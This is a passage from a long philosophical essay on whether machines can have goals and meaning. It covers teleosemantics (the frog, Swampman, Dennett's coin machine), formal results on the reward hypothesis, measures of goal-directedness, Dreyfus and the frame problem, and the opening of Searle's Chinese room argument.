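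On this account, the state that keeps Scheffler's cat at the mousehole can be about a mouse even when the hole is empty, because past states of that kind led cats to mice. The philosopher's stone is harder to explain, since no search for it ever succeeded. A theory of this kind has to build the alchemist's thought out of ideas that do have successful histories, such as those of stones, gold and one thing turning into another. That may be possible, but the explanation would be much less direct than the one for bees.

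#### The frog and the pellet

A frog flicks out its tongue at small dark things that move past it. In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and colleagues found cells in the frog's eye that respond to such things. A frog will also snap at and swallow small lead pellets thrown past it. It has made a mistake if the state in its brain means "food there", but not if the state means "small dark moving thing there".

On Millikan's theory, the state means food, because snapping helped the frog's ancestors only when there was food in front of them. Jerry Fodor objected that selection can't distinguish between the two readings. In the ponds where frogs evolved, nearly all small dark moving things were insects, so a frog that hunted insects would have caught the same meals and left as many descendants as one that hunted dark specks.

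Millikan has a good reply, which is that the ancestors survived because the things they swallowed were nourishing. They would have benefited from a pale insect but not from a dark speck with no nourishment. But this reply is based only on what helped the consumer, and one can also ask what the frog's eye is supposed to do. The philosopher Karen Neander argued that the state stands for something small, dark and moving, because this is what biologists say the healthy visual system detects. Even a frog with perfect eyes will snap at a pellet. On Millikan's account, it is still hard to say whether the state means an insect, food or a packet of protein, because the ancestors swallowed all three at once.

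Selection therefore provides a standard of correctness without a user, contrary to the interpretation claim. But the standard is loose. Although it rules out interpreting the frog as playing chess, it allows several interpretations that involve the same insect.

#### Swampman

Donald Davidson described a thought experiment in *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987). Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson is standing nearby. It reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy walks out of the swamp, appears to recognize Davidson's friends, moves into his house and appears to write articles on philosophy, and nobody can tell it from Davidson.

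Davidson thought that the copy, Swampman, doesn't recognize anyone, because it has never met them, and that it doesn't mean anything by "house", because it never learned the word. Millikan had already accepted an even stronger consequence of her own theory in 1984, that a being that came about by accident has no proper functions, because it has no ancestors. It would have no beliefs, hopes or fears, and strictly speaking its heart wouldn't be for pumping blood.

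Many philosophers think this refutes the theory, because Swampman would step out of the way of a bus and it seems perverse to deny that he noticed it. Defenders answer that they are explaining what beliefs are in creatures that actually exist. Chemists discovered that water is H₂O, and being able to imagine another liquid that looks and tastes the same is no objection to that discovery. This defense is reasonable if belief, like water, is a natural kind with a hidden nature. It is less convincing to anyone who thinks we already know enough about belief to recognize it in Swampman.

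The example also shows that the theory does not support computationalism. Swampman's brain goes through the same steps as Davidson's would have, so it implements the same computation, if it implements any. If Swampman understands nothing, then running the right computation, whatever it is, is not sufficient for understanding. Millikan thus reaches the critics' conclusion from different premises, since she requires only the right kind of history, not a person who gives symbols their meaning. Machines might have such a history too, since people keep and copy programs because of what they do.

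#### Dennett's coin machine

Daniel Dennett's *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality* (1987) describes a drinks machine in the United States that accepts quarters. A quarter puts the machine into an internal state, which Dennett calls Q, and the machine releases a drink. A metal disk of the right size and weight also puts it in state Q, and we would call that an error. If the owners send the machine to Panama, where the quarter-balboa has the same size, weight and metal as a US quarter, it works perfectly there. After a while, state Q means that someone has put in a quarter-balboa, and a tourist's US quarter causes an error.

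The machine's job has changed because its owners now keep it for a different reason, though nothing inside it has changed. There is no exact moment when state Q stopped being about quarters. While the machine was on the ship to Panama, the question of what state Q meant had no answer, and Dennett thinks we shouldn't look for one.

He then makes the same argument about frogs, imagining zookeepers who rescue an endangered species and feed the frogs by launching little food pellets past them. The frogs thrive, and their descendants have never seen a fly. At first we would say that the frogs mistook pellets for flies, but after enough generations we would say that they are right about pellets. Natural selection now has the role that the owners had in Panama. Dennett concludes that people are in the same position as the frogs and the drinks machine. On his view, evolution produced our brains for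 its own "reasons", so all intentionality is derived, including ours.

If Dennett is right that human meaning is derived from natural selection, critics can't say that machines have only derived meaning while people have the original kind. But "derived" is an odd word here. A road sign gets its meaning from people who already mean something by it, whereas natural selection has no thoughts to pass on. If meaning came out of a process that contained none, it would be original by the definition this debate normally uses. Dennett and Millikan agree about most of this history, so their disagreement is partly about whether to call human meaning "derived".

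The rest of the disagreement is substantive. Millikan thinks that history usually settles what an inner state means. Dennett thinks that where the functions are unclear, the meaning is unclear too, including in people. Searle and others find this impossible to believe about their own thoughts. They would say that I can be unsure what a frog's state means, but not whether I am thinking of a quarter or a quarter-balboa. People who insist that Swampman notices the bus rely on a similar conviction, that what someone is thinking now can't depend on what happened long ago. If that conviction is sound, explaining meaning by selection leaves something out in both cases.

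Selection explains goals better than feedback does, because it gives a reason why the frog's goal is food and not something else. It also partly answers the task claim. Nobody gave frogs the problem of finding food, and frogs that didn't solve it died. But the problem arose from living in a world where animals starve, not from rules for handling symbols. When a programmer simulates evolution, the program needs a rule for which candidates survive, and the programmer usually writes it.

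If Millikan is right, the acquisition claim is false as it stands, because meaning requires prior functions but not prior wants, and a heart has a function without wanting anything. (Functions also appear in theories of what a device computes, and some biologists trace goals to the way organisms maintain themselves.)

### Reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of computer science in which a program learns by trial and error. After each action, the program receives a number called a reward, and it gradually changes its behavior to get a higher total. In 2004 Richard Sutton, one of the founders of the field, proposed the reward hypothesis, which is that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be "well thought of" as maximizing the expected value of the sum of such rewards. The expected value is the average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. For example, if a cleaning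 robot got 10 points for reaching its charger and lost 1 point for every second on the way, its goal would be to reach the charger quickly.

Whether the hypothesis is true depends on what a goal is. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that it is trivially true if a goal is just one desired way of behaving. We can give a reward of +1 for every action that fits that behavior and −1 for every other action. This works for any behavior, including behavior with no purpose, so it can't show that the behavior had a purpose. The hypothesis becomes more interesting if a goal also ranks the alternatives, so that some failures are worse than others.

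Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, treat a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, which are sequences of observations and actions. The preferences also cover gambles, such as an even chance of one history or another. They prove that a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step, can express these preferences if and only if five conditions hold. Later rewards may count for less than earlier ones.

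| Condition | What it requires | A goal that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good | Caring about justice and mercy without being able to compare them |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Preferring A to B, B to C and C to A |
| Independence | Mixing A and B with the same chance of C doesn't change which is better | Going as fast as possible while keeping average risk below a limit |
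| Continuity | If B lies between A and C, some gamble on A and C is exactly as good as B | Refusing any chance of C, however small, for the sake of A |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Adding the same first step to two futures can shrink the difference between them but not reverse it | Wanting a choice to differ from an earlier one |

The first four conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice and are enough to give every history a number for how good it is. One could then define the reward for each step as the change in that number. But calculating this reward may require remembering everything that has happened so far. The fifth condition removes this need.

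These conditions are substantial restrictions. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) stresses that writing a goal as a reward assumes all the values involved can be compared on one scale. A defender of this approach can say that goals which break the conditions are irrational. That is plausible for someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, but much less plausible for someone who can't say how much mercy is worth a given amount of justice.

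#### A task that no such reward can express

A small example from Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, shows how the fifth condition can fail. We can picture its two states as rooms and its two actions as buttons. A machine alternates between a left room and a right room, whatever it does, and each room has a red button and a blue button. A policy is a rule for which button to press in each room. The task is to press red in one room and blue in the other, so two of the four possible policies are acceptable.

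Let us try some rewards. In the left room, red gives 3 points and blue gives 1. In the right room, red gives 2 points and blue gives 4. These are the totals for one visit to each room:

| Left room | Right room | Acceptable? | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Blue | Yes | 3 + 4 = 7 |
| Blue | Red | Yes | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| Red | Red | No | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| Blue | Blue | No | 1 + 4 = 5 |

One acceptable policy comes first, but the other comes last. The two acceptable totals add up to 10, and so do the two unacceptable ones. This will happen with any choice of numbers. Let *r*(left, red) be the reward for pressing red in the left room, and so on. Let *m* and *n* be the number of visits to the left and right rooms, with later visits counting for less if rewards are discounted. The buttons don't affect where the machine goes, so *m* and *n* are the same for every policy. If *V*(red, blue) is the value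 of pressing red on the left and blue on the right, then:

*V*(red, blue) = *m* · *r*(left, red) + *n* · *r*(right, blue)

*V*(blue, red) = *m* · *r*(left, blue) + *n* · *r*(right, red)

Adding these gives each of the four rewards once, with *m* in front of the left-room rewards and *n* in front of the right-room ones. Adding the values of the two unacceptable policies gives exactly the same four terms. Therefore:

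*V*(red, blue) + *V*(blue, red) = *V*(red, red) + *V*(blue, blue)

If both acceptable policies were better than both unacceptable ones, the left side would have to be larger than the right. So no reward that depends only on the room and the button can express the task.

The fifth condition requires that an earlier step never reverse the ranking of the same two futures. It fails here because, in the right room, blue is the better button if the machine pressed red in the left room, and red is better if it pressed blue.

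Abel and colleagues give a verbal argument for this result, and they state that changing how the machine moves or how much it discounts later rewards doesn't help. To check whether the problem is confined to artificial puzzles, they also tested small random environments, most with four states and three actions. They drew 200 sets of acceptable policies at a time and tested whether a reward could make exactly those policies optimal. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no such reward.

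This is easy to fix, though. If the machine's state includes the last button it pressed, a reward can express the task by giving a point whenever the machine presses the other color. The result therefore applies only to rewards that depend solely on the present situation, not to every way of putting a goal into numbers. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the exact conditions under which such rewards can express three other kinds of task: those with several objectives, those that involve attitudes to risk, and those that concern what the agent could do as well as what it does.

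#### Where the preferences come from

Even a reward that could express every goal would not answer the task claim. Abel and colleagues present their work as a story in which Alice translates a task she has in mind into a reward, and Bob, a learning agent, maximizes it. They suggest that reward explains how to express a task but not what a task is. Bowling and colleagues cover both an agent's own preferences and those of a designer. In either case, the theorem starts from the preferences and doesn't explain why anyone has them.

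The interpretation claim also has a version for rewards. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, ask what a reward of 7 means. By itself it means nothing, because doubling every reward changes 7 to 14 and leaves the preferred behavior as it was. They treat reward numbers as syntax and preferences between ways of behaving as what the numbers mean. (They also restate the 2021 result as if it held in every finite environment. That is too strong, because in an environment with only one state we can always reward the acceptable actions and no others.)

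In one of their examples, a runner wants to finish a marathon in under four hours and, to stay motivated, rewards herself whenever she beats the previous day's time. The best way to collect these rewards is to repeatedly get slower and then improve again, which doesn't serve her goal. She needs a matching penalty for getting slower, but only someone who knows what the rewards are for can see that the first scheme was wrong. This only partly supports the interpretation claim, because a preference might simply be a fact about how an agent tends to choose, in which case the numbers would have a meaning without an outside user. But by that definition the marble would also have a preference, since it tends to end up at the bottom of the bowl.

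Reward therefore describes goals precisely but doesn't explain them. It doesn't settle the acquisition claim either, since receiving a number doesn't by itself make a system want or mean anything. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) suggests a way to combine reward with selection. A bacterium has instrumental goals within its lifetime, such as following chemical trails and keeping its acidity stable. These serve a terminal goal that operates across generations. The paper argues that the reward hypothesis was meant for processes with a fixed objective, and that open-ended evolution is goal-directed in a different way. If so, the bacterium's ancestry might explain the behavior that a reward summarizes.

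### Measuring goal-directedness

We can also start from behavior and ask how strongly it suggests a goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) bases a measure on Dennett's idea that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when this helps us predict what it does. The measure compares predictions that assume the system is pursuing a particular goal with some degree of skill with predictions that assume it acts at random.

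In the example, a mouse is in the middle of a corridor, with cheese at either the left or the right end. The mouse goes toward the cheese 80% of the time.

1. For every level of success, find the most random behavior that achieves it. Here the best match is a mouse that goes toward the cheese with probability 0.8.
2. Score this prediction by the average logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse did. This is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50.
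3. Subtract the score of a coin toss, which is ln 0.5, or about −0.69.

The result is 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. Doubling the value of the cheese does not change the score. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behavior is just as far from random. The paper mentions that one could give such a mouse a negative score.

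The measure depends heavily on which variables we choose. If we allow goals about the system's own actions, anything that behaves predictably gets the top score, because we can always define a reward of +1 for doing whatever it does. The researchers avoid this by choosing variables outside the system, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese. If they overlook the variable the system actually controls, the score can be misleadingly low.

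They also tested the measure on a simulated agent that crosses a small grid to reach a goal while avoiding a cliff. As they made the agent's moves more random, its score fell. They then enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four, giving the agent an optimal policy each time. Its score for the assigned goal fell, since reaching an easy goal is weak evidence of aiming for it. When they used a program to search for the goal that best fitted the agent's behavior, the score stayed high. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so its behavior fitted a narrower goal, containing only those squares, better than the assigned one.

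In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no such measure can be objective. In one of their examples, the mouse is in a maze with no cheese, so every route is equally good. MacDermott and colleagues had proved that their measure gives zero in such cases. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is then also the highest possible score, so the measure doesn't distinguish a mouse that is searching from one that is wandering at random.

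This is the same problem as Scheffler's cat at the empty mousehole. If the score measures the evidence that this maze provides, zero is correct, but it doesn't show that the mouse isn't looking for anything. One could put cheese in the maze and see whether the mouse goes to it, and MacDermott and colleagues suggest that such interventions might separate real goals from accidental ones. That wouldn't help with the alchemists, because there is no philosopher's stone to put in the laboratory.

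Rajcic and Søgaard's argument about detail is stronger. The mouse may be after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, or it may only have learned to look for something yellow. Experiments can rule out some of these descriptions, for example by offering the mouse yellow wax. But each experiment leaves further descriptions that fit equally well, as with the frog and its insects.

Rajcic and Søgaard also looked for goals inside systems. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained other programs to tell from a network's stored numbers which task it had learned. These programs did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard infer that the networks don't encode their goals directly. The experiment only weakly supports this, because a better method of reading the numbers might have succeeded. Running each network on new examples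 and seeing how it sorts them should reveal its task, even though the stored numbers look uninformative.

Their general conclusion is that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a model fits a system. But a thermometer reading also depends on the thermometer, and temperature still doesn't depend on who measures it. Once we have chosen the variables and the alternatives, it is an objective question whether a mouse's behavior is easier to predict if we assume it is after cheese. People make those choices, so the measure does depend on interpretation, but it doesn't follow that the mouse's hunger depends on an observer.

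## Deciding what is relevant, from 1965

Before anyone can measure whether a mouse is seeking cheese, someone has to decide that the cheese is relevant and the color of the walls is not. People make such decisions all day, mostly without noticing. In the 1960s the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that digital computers could not make them, because facts become relevant only in light of human needs and a situation one already understands.

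### Dreyfus and the horse race

The RAND Corporation, an American research organization where Dreyfus's brother Stuart worked, recruited Dreyfus to evaluate the AI research of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon (Brey, 2001). Their programs proved theorems in logic and solved puzzles. In 1957 Simon had predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and prove an important new theorem. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) replied that such programs succeeded only where somebody had already divided the problem into definite pieces.

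Dreyfus's example was betting on horses. A bettor usually considers a horse's age, its jockey and its past results. But the horse's allergy to goldenrod or the jockey's recent fight with the owner may also matter. A program that checks every fact that might matter will never finish, and one that works from a fixed list will sometimes miss the decisive fact. Choosing extra facts at random doesn't help, because the program would need a complete list to choose from, and nobody can write one outside games like chess. Dreyfus thought people keep such possibilities on the fringes of consciousness, without examining each one.

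Newell and Simon had written, with their colleague J. C. Shaw, that in creative thinking "part of the task was to formulate the problem itself". Dreyfus argued that a program could not do this part:

1. To work on a badly defined problem, a program needs to know which facts are relevant.
2. A second program, a planner, could select them.
3. But selecting them is also a badly defined problem, so the planner needs a third program to tell it what to look for.
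4. This continues forever, unless at some stage a programmer draws the distinction between relevant and irrelevant.

In Dreyfus's view, people avoid the regress because they have needs. Relevance depends on goals, which depend on needs, and needs are often vague at first. Someone who can't settle to work may open a window, put on some music and finally phone a friend before realizing they were lonely. Nobody could have given a program this need as a starting fact, because it became definite only when something satisfied it.

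Dreyfus developed the criticism in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* quotes his description of a "regress of contexts" from a later edition. The article gives the example of a robot taking a cup from a cupboard. If the robot is making tea, it matters that the cup is now within reach of the teapot. If it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that the shelf is now bare. A rule could tell the robot how to recognize which job it is doing, but which clues count would depend on a wider situation, and so on.

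### Whether the regress must continue

The computer scientist Seymour Papert attacked the report in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He complained, among other things, that when Dreyfus couldn't imagine how an algorithm would do something, he took this as a reason to think that none could. Chess supports Papert's complaint. Dreyfus had argued that a chess program needs a definition of "danger", and that a good definition must mention things like forced mates, which can't be defined without returning to danger. The program would therefore have to play crudely or get stuck in a loop. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. It evaluated positions using fixed approximations, but it looked so many moves ahead that they were good enough. Its win is weaker evidence about horse races, because the rules of chess settle in advance everything that can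 happen on the board.

Step 3 is the weak point in the regress because it assumes that selecting always requires a further act of selecting. A thermostat responds to temperature and not to humidity without any part of it deciding that humidity is irrelevant. Programs likewise end in operations that the machine simply performs. Brain processes must end in something similar, or people would face the regress too. Dreyfus could accept this, since he allowed that a programmer might stop the regress. He would still object that the programmer then fixes in advance what counts as relevant, while new cases like the goldenrod keep arising. This is a good objection to using fixed lists, but not yet to computation in general.

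The AI researcher Drew McDermott pointed out that people miss relevant facts too, so a robot doesn't have to be perfect. Jerry Fodor replied that we still need to know how a thinker decides where to stop looking. McDermott's answer is enough for an engineer, who can accept some mistakes, but an explanation of human thinking also has to show how people usually manage to stop looking at a sensible point.

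### The frame problem in logic

In 1969 the AI researchers John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described a related difficulty they called the frame problem, which is how to state in logic what an action leaves unchanged.

Suppose a red chair is in the house, and we have two rules: painting a thing a color gives it that color, and moving a thing to a place puts it there. We paint the chair blue and then move it to the garden. Anyone would say that there is now a blue chair in the garden, but this doesn't follow from the rules, because moving the chair could change its color without breaking either of them. We have to add two "frame axioms", which state that painting a thing doesn't change its location and that moving it doesn't change its color.

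| Moment | What follows from the two rules | What follows with the frame axioms |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | Red, in the house | Red, in the house |
| After painting | Blue, position unknown | Blue, in the house |
| After moving | Color unknown, in the garden | Blue, in the garden |

Most actions leave most properties unchanged, so the number of frame axioms is nearly the number of actions times the number of properties. With 100 actions and 500 properties, that is almost 50,000 axioms.

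We could more simply state once that everything stays the same unless there is evidence to the contrary. But that rule has exceptions we may think of only later, such as moving the chair into a pot of paint. In classical logic, adding a premise never removes a conclusion, so logicians developed systems in which a new exception can cancel an earlier conclusion.

These systems had trouble with the Yale shooting problem, a simple story that Steve Hanks and McDermott published in 1987. Someone loads a gun, waits, and fires at a man. We expect the man to die. But a logic that only assumes as few exceptions as possible to the rule that things stay the same also allows the gun to become unloaded during the wait, so that the man survives. The man's death counts as one exception, and so does the gun becoming unloaded, so the logic doesn't favor either outcome.

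Raymond Reiter's solution was to write one formula for each property, covering all the actions that affect it. A thing is blue after an action if the action was painting it blue, or if it was already blue and the action wasn't painting it another color. A loaded gun stays loaded unless someone fires or unloads it, so it stays loaded while someone waits. The number of formulas grows with the number of properties, not with the number of properties times the number of actions. Logicians have found other solutions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy regards the narrow problem as more or less solved. But Reiter's formulas are correct only if their lists of causes are complete, so someone has to think of every way a thing could change color, including falling into a pot of paint.

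### The robot and the bomb

Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) introduces the wider problem with a story about three robots. The first learns that its spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb, so it pulls the wagon out. The robot knew that the bomb was also on the wagon, but it hadn't worked out that pulling the wagon out would bring the bomb along.

The designers build a second robot that deduces the side effects of its plans. The bomb explodes just after this robot proves that pulling out the wagon won't change the color of the walls. The designers then build a third robot that labels each consequence as relevant or irrelevant. It sits outside the room, adding thousands of irrelevant consequences to a list of things to ignore, until the bomb goes off.

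A better notation for unchanged facts would not have saved the third robot, because it had to examine each fact before ignoring it. Better knowledge would not have been enough either. Dennett imagines that the second robot knows the exact probability of everything that might happen, such as 0.997 for the bomb staying on the wagon and 0.999996 for there being no live elephants in the room. The robot still has to find the fact about the bomb among all the others before time runs out.

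One shortcut is to update only the facts that an action directly concerns. The tea-making robot would then record that the cup has left the cupboard, but not that the spoon in it has left too. Fodor held that no such boundary is safe, because anything a thinker knows might turn out to be relevant. Fast searching doesn't solve this problem. A search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, but someone has to see that the two are worth looking up together.

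Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, considers the philosophers' versions of the problem only superficially related to the original. He is right that they are different problems, and solving one need not solve the other. But they are connected, because the logical solutions work where somebody has already decided which causes to list, and the wider problem is about that decision. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, describes the wider problem as explaining how "non-magical systems" respond to what is relevant in their situation.

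Dennett asked how he manages to make himself a midnight snack. He has to know that beer poured into a glass is no longer in the bottle and that mayonnaise doesn't dissolve knives, but he never runs through such facts. He therefore credited AI researchers with discovering a problem that everyone has, and thought that many of Dreyfus's complaints had been about it all along. He also doubted that stored routines could solve it, because a system that can't learn from its errors will act like an insect when something unexpected happens.

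### Relevance learned from examples

In a neural network, simple units pass numbers along connections of different strengths, and training adjusts the strengths. A very small network can show how training picks out relevant features. Suppose the network has to predict how many seconds late a horse will finish. Its only inputs are whether the track is wet and whether the jockey is wearing a green cap. A wet track slows the horse by 4 seconds, and the cap makes no difference. Both strengths start at 0, and the prediction is the sum of the strengths for the features that are present. After each race, training changes each of those strengths by half the error.

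| Race | Features present | Predicted delay | Actual delay | New strengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wet track, green cap | 0 | 4 | Wet 2, cap 2 |
| 2 | Green cap | 2 | 0 | Wet 2, cap 1 |
| 3 | Wet track | 2 | 4 | Wet 3, cap 1 |
| 4 | Green cap | 1 | 0 | Wet 3, cap 0.5 |
| 5 | Wet track | 3 | 4 | Wet 3.5, cap 0.5 |

If this continues, the strengths approach 4 and 0. Nobody wrote a rule that wet ground matters and caps don't. The program needs no list of things to ignore, because a feature with a strength of 0 adds nothing.

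However, a person chose the two features and decided that delays were worth predicting. Large language models, which learn to predict text, depend less on the first kind of help, because nobody picks out in advance which facts in a text will matter. A mechanism called attention calculates how much each word should draw on the words before it, so a fact can count for a lot in one conversation and for almost nothing in another. The model processes all the text it is given, but quickly and largely in parallel, and it uses what it learned in training without going through stored facts one by one. The third robot's problem therefore doesn't arise in the same form.

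All this is still a formal procedure, which an ordinary digital computer can follow. So Dreyfus was wrong in 1965 if he meant that no digital computer could find what is relevant without a prior list. Some biologists hold that no algorithm can determine relevance, and tests on open-ended work measure how well current systems do it. Dreyfus had approvingly quoted the engineer Claude Shannon's suggestion that tasks such as translation might need a new type of computer, whose individual components don't perform simple, easily described functions. A neural network fits this description fairly well, although it can run on an ordinary digital computer.

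Dreyfus later accepted that networks don't need explicit rules, but he doubted that they would generalize as people do. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), he and his brother Stuart argued that a network can generalize from the same examples in many ways. They thought it must share human needs, desires and emotions and have a humanlike body to find on its own the similarities that people find. They also told a story, possibly apocryphal, about a network that seemed to recognize tanks in photographs but had learned to distinguish between kinds of lighting.

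The racing program shows that the problem is real. If jockeys had worn green caps in every wet race and in no others, the strengths would have stayed at 2 and 2, and the cap would have got half the credit. But a few races with only one of the two features were enough to correct this. More varied examples can do much of what Dreyfus expected a body to do, though, like people's experience, they never exclude every odd generalization.

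Dreyfus returned to the subject in 2008. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had built robots that respond directly to their surroundings without keeping a detailed inner model of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dreyfus objected that the robots respond only to fixed features of the environment and not to changes in what is significant. He preferred Walter Freeman's theory of the brain, in which past experience shapes a set of "attractors", patterns of activity into which the brain settles. This theory offers a mechanism for recognizing familiar situations. For unfamiliar ones, Dreyfus relied on people's background familiarity with the world, without explaining how they use it to work out what matters.

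In *Turing's Mistake* (copyright 2027), the computer scientist Peter Denning returns to Dreyfus's earlier position. Denning's subject is tacit knowledge, Polanyi's term for what people know but can't put into words. According to the publisher's 2026 announcement, *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, one of Denning's examples is a virtuoso violinist who can't tell a pupil how to play beautifully. Another is Cyc, a project that spent 40 years writing down common sense and reached 25 million entries without capturing what makes someone an expert. Denning also describes a regress in which the assumptions behind any conversation rest on earlier conversations, which rest on still earlier ones.

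Cyc is good evidence that people can't write all their knowledge down. Denning concludes that machines can't acquire the rest, because data must be encoded before a machine can process it. That doesn't follow, because people can record good playing without describing it, and a network can learn from the recordings. Denning even expects neural networks to develop tacit knowledge of their own, which people won't be able to read. If so, the disagreement is only about whether machines can have the same tacit knowledge as people.

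### Caring about the answer

Suppose a thirsty person asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator and is told that there is, in the cells of the eggplant. The answer is true but useless to them. The example comes from *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), by the computer scientist Terry Winograd and the former Chilean minister Fernando Flores. Winograd had earlier written a well-known program that discussed and moved toy blocks in a simulated world. Topos Institute's *Care at the Edge of Automation* (2025) recalls the book's warning that hidden assumptions about thinking and communication guide technical research, sometimes in the wrong direction.

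Winograd and Flores rejected the assumption that language mainly transmits information. They held that to speak is to commit oneself. Someone who says there is water in the refrigerator takes responsibility for that water being of some use to the listener. A computer can't take on responsibilities, so in their view it only carries the commitments of the people who program and use it. When an airline's website confirms a seat, for example, the airline is making the promise. But a clerk at a ticket counter also makes promises for the airline and understands them perfectly well, though unlike the website she can make promises of her own.

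The philosopher John Haugeland put the complaint more bluntly in 1979, writing that the trouble with AI is that computers "don't give a damn". According to an essay in Epoché Magazine (2023), he later argued that people have to get the world right because their ability to go on being who they are depends on it, whereas a computer has nothing like that to lose.

An obvious difficulty for this view is that people often find what is relevant to things they don't care about. A bored travel agent can pick out the right flights for a trip that means nothing to him. Haugeland's defenders can answer that the agent cares about something, such as keeping his job, and knows from his own life what it is like to miss a train. This answer is plausible for people, who learned about the world by living in it, but it leaves open whether something could learn the same distinctions from records of other people's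 lives.

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist whom Haugeland influenced, drew a finer distinction between "reckoning" and "judgment" in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Reckoning, his term for what computers do, is calculation with representations, and he grants that they are extremely good at it. Judgment requires a thinker to distinguish the world from its own representations of it, and to be committed to the world when the two disagree. For example, a nurse uses judgment when she stops trusting a chart that shows a normal temperature because the patient's forehead is burning. Smith doesn't claim that only people could ever have judgment.

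A programmer could make a machine check its records against a thermometer and use the thermometer reading when the two disagree. Smith could reply that the reading is only another representation, but the nurse also depends on signals, from the nerves in her hand. What distinguishes her from the machine must therefore be her responsibility for the patient, not her access to the forehead, which brings Smith's view close to Haugeland's.

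It also matters where a system's goals come from. Science and Culture Today's *Is Anyone Home in the Machine?* (2026) reports the views of Gaurav Suri and Jay McClelland, who explain both human minds and language models by networks of simple units. They write that current AI systems "generally lack goal systems of their own" and that the goals organizing their behavior belong largely to the designers, who choose the training data and rewards. They concede this to the task claim even though they think the two kinds of network work on the same principles. The concession concerns present designs, not what computation can do, and Suri thinks engineers could someday build AI systems with their own goal systems.

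David Weinberger, a Harvard researcher, has recently revived the view of the philosopher Martin Heidegger, on whom Dreyfus also drew, that people encounter things through their purposes and concerns. In his essay for the MIT Press Reader, as summarized by the Vietnamese news site Kiến Thức, an empty jar can be a drinking cup or a plant pot, depending on what someone needs. Hunger makes people look for food and pain makes them avoid danger, but a chatbot can only describe hunger and pain. Weinberger concludes that chatbots lack consciousness. His jar example bears more directly on the acquisition claim, because it makes the jar's meaning depend on wanting something. But a chatbot can recommend the jar to a thirsty person and to a gardener, each time for the right reason, so it can find what is relevant to a need without having that need. Weinberger would have to show that it couldn't do this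 with understanding unless it had some needs of its own.

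## The Chinese room, from 1980

A chatbot can recommend a jar to a thirsty person without ever having been thirsty, but whether it understands its own recommendation is a separate question. John Searle, a philosopher and colleague of Dreyfus at Berkeley, gave the best-known argument that no program is enough to make a computer understand anything, however good its answers are.

### The restaurant and the room

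Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, discussed programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about stories. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* identifies his example as the Script Applier Mechanism, or SAM. A script is a stored outline of what usually happens in a familiar setting. In a restaurant script, a customer orders, the food arrives, and the customer eats, pays and leaves. Suppose a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. People asked whether he ate the hamburger say no, even though the answer isn't in the story. Schank's program could give the same answer by using what it had stored about restaurants.

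Searle used "strong AI" to mean the view that a computer with the right program literally understands stories, and that the program explains how people understand them. Strong AI is a form of computationalism. He did not object to "weak AI", the view that programs are useful tools for studying the mind.

Searle imagines being locked in a room. He knows no Chinese, and the characters look like meaningless squiggles to him. The people outside give him a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with rules in English for matching it to the first. A third batch comes with more English rules, which tell him which characters to hand back. He recognizes the characters only by their shapes. Although he doesn't know it, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the English rules the program and whatever he hands back the answers. In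 time the rules become so good, and he becomes so quick at following them, that his answers look like a native Chinese speaker's. He also gets stories and questions in English, and he answers those questions in the ordinary way.

To readers outside the room, Searle's Chinese answers are as good as his English ones. But he understands the English stories and nothing of the Chinese ones. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so he concludes that it understands nothing either. He accepts that understanding comes in degrees, and says that he understands French less well than English and German less well than French, but he writes that the computer's understanding is zero.

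Others had already imagined people doing a computer's work. In 1948 Turing wrote about a chess program that a person could carry out on paper without knowing how to play chess. In Anatoly Dneprov's story "The Game" (1961), 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium for four hours, passing binary numbers to one another. The next day they learn that they translated a sentence from Portuguese. In Searle's version one person does everything, so he can tell us what it is like.

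### The argument as three axioms

In 1984 Searle restated the argument, which Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out as follows:

1. Programs are purely formal, or syntactic.
2. Human minds have mental contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax by itself is neither constitutive of semantic content nor sufficient for it.
4. Therefore, programs by themselves are neither constitutive of minds nor sufficient for them.

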